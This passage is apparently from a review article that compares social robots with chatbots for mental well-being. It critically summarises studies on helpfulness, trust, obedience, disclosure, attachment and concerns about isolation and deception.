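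A poor voice can cancel out any advantage a robot gains from having a body. In *Botson*, a pilot study by Abu-raddaha, Bellaire and colleagues (2026), six people did a crossword with help from a small robot and from the voice version of ChatGPT, both using GPT-4o. They rated ChatGPT 4.33 out of 5 for helpfulness and the robot 2.83. Half of them found the robot more fun, but they preferred ChatGPT's natural voice and smoother conversation. Six people are too few to establish much, but the complaint about the robot's voice is plausible, because laboratory robots compete with chatbot voices built by companies with large budgets.

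These outside experiments were all short, and none measured whether anyone's mental health improved. The wider literature doesn't provide this evidence either. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 86 studies of robots that use language models and called the research "largely exploratory." They excluded agents with no body, so their review can't show whether robots do better than chatbots.

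### What chatbots do on their own

Much of the evidence on chatbots and well-being comes from studies without robots. The 2025 randomized trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot built on a language model, compared people who used it with people on a waiting list. Such a trial can show whether a chatbot helps people, but not whether giving the chatbot a physical body would help them more.

The same is true of a four-week randomized study by OpenAI and MIT. According to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), it compared a text chatbot with two voice chatbots, one neutral and one more engaging, and compared personal conversations with other kinds. The study measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports that,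 across all the groups, people became slightly less lonely but socialized slightly less. Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so the holidays or the time of year could account for both changes.

Longer-term chatbot use appears less benign. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters, and followed up with 439 of them about a year later. The most intensive users at the start tended to be heavy users at follow-up, when heavier use was associated with lower well-being. Heavier users also spent less time with other people in person.

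Zhang and colleagues conclude that this loss of human contact mainly explains the link with well-being, but their figures support a weaker claim. On a scale where 1 would mean well-being changes in step with use, the part of the link explained by human contact is about −0.02. The remaining part is larger, at −0.05 to −0.06, although it is not statistically significant. The study is also observational, and the researchers measured later use, human contact and well-being in the same survey. People who were already unhappy or isolated may have turned to the chatbot for company.

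Character.AI's heaviest users are engaged, in that they keep coming back, but they are somewhat worse off. If a robot holds people's attention better than a chatbot, it could help them more or take up more of the time they would have spent with other people. Matarić told Communications of the ACM that intelligent agents could leave vulnerable people more isolated, and that these agents should be connecting people with one another.

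One student in the dormitory study said Blossom had suggested talking to people who really cared, and the student went to a best friend for help with problems they had been putting off. Blossom's advice came from GPT-3.5, the same model the chatbot used.

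## Trust, disclosure and attachment

The student who took Blossom's advice and went to a friend had good reason to do so, but a robot that can persuade someone to seek help might also persuade them to do something unwise. If Matarić is right that a body makes an agent better at motivating people, it should also make the agent better at influencing them, whether or not its advice is good.

### Obeying and trusting

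Two early experiments at MIT tested whether people trust a robot more than a character on a screen. In the first, which Kidd and Breazeal describe in *Effect of a Robot on User Perceptions* (2004), 32 people took instructions from a robot, an animated version of the robot and a person. They saw only the eyes of each, through a slot, which limited other differences between the three. A recorded voice asked them to pick up colored blocks and put them back.

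People rated the robot as more enjoyable, credible and informative than the animation. Their ratings of fairness and reliability, which are also part of trust, did not differ significantly between the two. These results are probably less certain than the published statistics imply, because the analysis appears to treat more than 2,000 answers from only 32 people as independent.

In the second experiment, 82 people either met a robot that could lean toward them across a table or saw the same robot live on television. Half ranked 12 items by how useful they would be in a desert, then heard the robot's suggestions. The others heard it give a lesson about Nunavut, a Canadian territory. Kidd and Breazeal reported no significant difference between the robot in the room and the one on television. They concluded that people respond to a robot because it is a real object, wherever it is, while an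 animated character is fictional.

The fuller results in Kidd's master's thesis, *Sociable Robots* (2003), give more support to physical presence. When the robot was in the room, people believed more strongly that it had their interests in mind (p < 0.01, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time). They also trusted it somewhat more, but that result (p < 0.07) missed the usual threshold of 0.05. Because Kidd tested eight measures, there was roughly an 8% chance that at least one would reach p < 0.01 by luck.

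To measure persuasion, Kidd used software that made the robot's ranking by reshuffling each person's own ranking in a fixed way, so everyone started out disagreeing with the robot by the same amount. Kidd then measured how far people moved toward the robot's answers. They moved further when the robot was in the room, though again the difference was not statistically significant. The task had a clearer effect on trust than the robot's presence did. People trusted the robot more after working on the ranking with it than after listening to its lesson.

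A later experiment measured whether people obeyed a humanoid robot that was either in the room or on live video. The robot asked them to move books. People readily greeted it and cooperated with it in both cases, but they were more likely to comply with an odd request, to throw a book in the bin, when it was in the room. The difference remained when the researchers added 3D information to the video to make the robot's gestures clearer, so confusion about what the robot meant is unlikely to explain it.

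The researchers used the odd request to test trust, but people can obey a robot without trusting it. They might throw a book away because they think the robot has a good reason, because refusing feels rude, or because they assume the experimenters planned it. Physical distance isn't a clear measure of trust either, since people in this experiment gave the robot more space when it was in the room, whereas Kidd's participants sat closer to the robot than to the television.

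People also don't always follow the advice of the agent they like more. In an experiment by Yamato and colleagues, a rabbit on a screen and a small robot rabbit each recommended names for colors. People felt closer to the robot but followed the on-screen rabbit's advice more often. But *The benefit of being physically present*, a survey of 33 experiments, concluded that robots are more persuasive in the room than on a screen, even when the screen shows the same robot. Like the 2019 review, the survey did not pool the results, so it gives no overall estimate of how much more persuasive they are.

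Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) report in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* that people grow more suspicious of a humanoid robot when it makes errors, especially if it is an expressive conversation partner. This is a problem for a robot coach, because expressiveness is one of the main things a face and body are supposed to add.

### What people tell a robot

Much therapy requires people to talk about things they would rather keep to themselves. *Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises* compares what the students in Matarić's dormitory study typed to the robot and to the chatbot. Four trained undergraduates read the transcripts of all 26 students in the two groups. They judged whether each reply revealed much about the student's opinions and emotions, whether it gave much factual detail about the student, and whether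 the student was actively engaged in the exercise.

| Average share of replies | Robot, first day | Robot, last day | Chatbot, first day | Chatbot, last day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich in opinion or emotion | 27% | 42% | 20% | 12% |
| Actively engaged | 84% | 90% | 79% | 69% |

Here the researchers directly compared the two groups' changes, which they had not done for distress. The changes differed significantly for opinion and emotion (p = 0.01) and for engagement (p = 0.03). The robot had no significant effect on how much factual information students disclosed about themselves. Judging the replies took some interpretation, but the four readers agreed on opinion and emotion about 80% of the time, well above chance.

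This is probably the best evidence from the dormitory study for Matarić's view, but it has weaknesses. The analysis uses only two days per student, and the last day did not come at the same point for everyone. Sessions were optional in the second week, and students with the chatbot did more of them, so boredom may explain some of the decline in their replies. The robot's voice may also have encouraged students to say more.

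Disclosing more may not have made the students feel better, either. The researchers did not test whether students who disclosed more became less distressed. The students with worksheets had no agent to confide in, yet their distress fell the most.

An older experiment found that people disclosed less to a robot in the room than to versions on a screen. Powers, Kiesler and colleagues (2007), in *Comparing a Computer Agent with a Humanoid Robot*, asked 113 people about their health and habits. They randomly assigned each person to a robot in the room, the same robot projected live on a large screen, or an animated version of it on either a monitor or the large screen. The robot or animation spoke, and people typed their answers. Some questions were embarrassing, such as whether they had ever deliberately said something to hurt someone.

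| Average result | Animation on monitor | Animation on large screen | Robot on large screen | Robot in room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words about their own bad behavior | 28.6 | 22.6 | 16.3 | 15.7 |
| Minutes spent in conversation | 12.6 | 13.0 | 13.8 | 13.7 |
| Rating for trustworthiness | 3.64 | 3.89 | 4.04 | 4.33 |

People wrote significantly less about their bad behavior to the robots than to the animated characters, although they spent longer with the robots and rated them more highly. The researchers tested the ratings for six traits together, so the result for trustworthiness alone is less certain. People also remembered less of what the robot in the room had told them. On average, they recalled 1.4 of the activities it had recommended for keeping the mind active, compared with 2.5 for those who had talked to the animation.

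Powers and colleagues think people worry more about being judged by a robot, as they do in front of another person. Physical presence cannot be the whole explanation, because people wrote almost as little to the robot on video as to one in the room. This fits Kidd and Breazeal's idea that what matters is whether people think of the agent as real.

Some of the conflict with the dormitory study may arise because the two studies measured different kinds of disclosure. Powers and colleagues counted words about misbehavior, while Matarić's team measured the share of replies that were rich in opinion or emotion. Someone could write less to a robot and still fill a larger share of their replies with feelings. The tasks also differed. People expect to talk about feelings in a therapy exercise, but have little reason to confess to unkindness in a health interview.

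Repeated contact is the most interesting explanation. The interview lasted under 15 minutes, and the gap in the dormitory study was small on the first day, when the median student with the chatbot was slightly more open than the median student with the robot (26% of replies against 22%). By the last day, the medians were 8% for the chatbot and 46% for the robot. Perhaps people are guarded with a robot at first and open up once they know it, which would also fit Mutlu's suggestion that people don't confide in a stranger. But the two studies also compared the robot with different alternatives, a talking face in one and silent text in the other. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to ask the same questions over several weeks through a robot and an animated version of it.

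Even if people feel judged by a robot, they may feel less judged than by a person. In an interview with the University of Chicago, the computer scientist Sarah Sebo described research in her lab in which children read aloud to a robot or to an adult. The children showed less anxiety with the robot, as measured by their heart rates and the unsteadiness in their voices. In another of her studies, people told a robot about a personal problem, and it either moved on or first gave one sentence of empathy. That sentence, which a chatbot could also supply, greatly improved the rapport people felt.

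### Getting attached

In their 2019 review, Deng and colleagues, including Matarić, warn that making a robot engaging can also lead to undesirable influence, unrealistic expectations and a feeling of having been deceived. They add that people can become attached to a robot, so taking it away may cause grief and anxiety. Their evidence for grief is weak, because the paper they cite, by Passman and Weisberg (1975), is about young children with their mothers and blankets.

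People get attached to robots, even ones without a face. Sebo says that when the Roomba robot vacuum first came out, owners who sent theirs in for repair and received a new one wanted the original back. She says people who need a replacement phone are happy to get a newer one. Kidd mentions children and adults who became attached to a robotic doll called My Real Baby. He suggests that attachment, though not always desirable, may make a robot more effective at jobs such as helping a child with lessons.

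A study from Sebo's lab suggests that robots can teach children without relying on attachment, so designers may be able to remove the risk without losing the benefit. Her graduate student Lauren Wright said that elementary school students learned social and emotional skills from either a robot with a personality and backstory or a more factual one, and that those with the factual robot were better at applying the lessons.

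Touch and loneliness may also affect how people respond. In 2006, Lee and colleagues compared a robot with an on-screen version in two experiments with 32 people each. People felt more social presence with the robot than with the on-screen version when they could touch it, and less when they could not. In both experiments, lonely people felt more social presence and responded more positively to the agents than others did. The samples were small, and the meta-analysis by Esterwood and colleagues found no significant difference in social presence between physical and virtual robots overall. Still, if lonely people respond most strongly, those with the most to gain from a companion robot may also be the most likely to depend on it.

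Matarić's former company, Embodied, made Moxie, a companion robot for children, and then went out of business. A child still has a teddy bear after its maker fails, but a robot that relies on its maker's servers can stop working. Rowlands (2026), in *What Happens When a Kid's Robot Best Friend Dies?*, recommends a magazine feature on companion robots for neurodivergent children and asks whether they can deliver "for the long haul". The closure shows that children risk losing these robots, but not how many grieve or for how long. To find out, researchers would have to follow families before and after a loss and compare them with families whose child lost a favorite app.

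Blossom's open design reduces part of this risk because owners can repair the robot themselves. But in the dormitory study, the robot used an OpenAI model for conversation, and owners do not control that model.

But even a soft body doesn't guarantee attachment. Schlosser (2026), in *Kids go from curious to frustrated playing with AI-stuffed toys*, reports University of Washington research in which children quickly went from curious to frustrated and then hostile once the AI toys started chatting.

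Deception is a separate worry, because a robot can mislead someone who never becomes attached to it. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a system that pretends to care is deceptive, which is a problem unless the benefit outweighs the deception. *Assistive robots for the social management of health* (2020) raises the most concern about people with cognitive impairments, who may believe the robot shares their feelings.

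Both arguments also apply to chatbots, but a body may strengthen them. Sebo says giving an LLM a robot's face and body makes it "even more real" than a text conversation. This is her judgment as a researcher, not a measured result, but it is plausible because a text box has nothing like Blossom's breathing movements.

### Connecting people with one another

Matarić told Communications of the ACM that she worries about isolation, and specifically that vulnerable people will be told to "just rely on their agent". A clinic or school short of staff might use a cheap robot as a reason to provide less human help, even to people who would rather have a person. Rosalsky (2026), in *The Trojan Teddy Bear*, reports a similar concern from a child-development expert, who sees real promise in AI toys and robots but fears they will crowd out the human relationships children need most.

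Matarić argues that people should not have to choose between agents and other people. She said the relation has to be "human-human-agent", with the agent helping to connect people. *Assistive robots for the social management of health* also proposes robots that support relationships between people instead of acting as companions themselves. This would also make deception less of a problem, since the person's main bond would be with someone who can return it.

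There is little evidence so far that robots help people connect with one another. Nash's "social bridge", a robot that connects an autistic child with other children, was an idea, not a result. In 2020, Birmingham, Matarić and colleagues reported on a support group in which a robot led students who didn't know one another in a discussion of academic stress. The students' trust in one another rose significantly over the session. But strangers who talk about their troubles may come to trust one another whoever leads the conversation, so it isn't clear how much the robot contributed.

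Researchers could test whether a robot acts as a social bridge by counting how often a child talks to other children when the robot is present, when a tablet game replaces it, and some weeks after both are removed.
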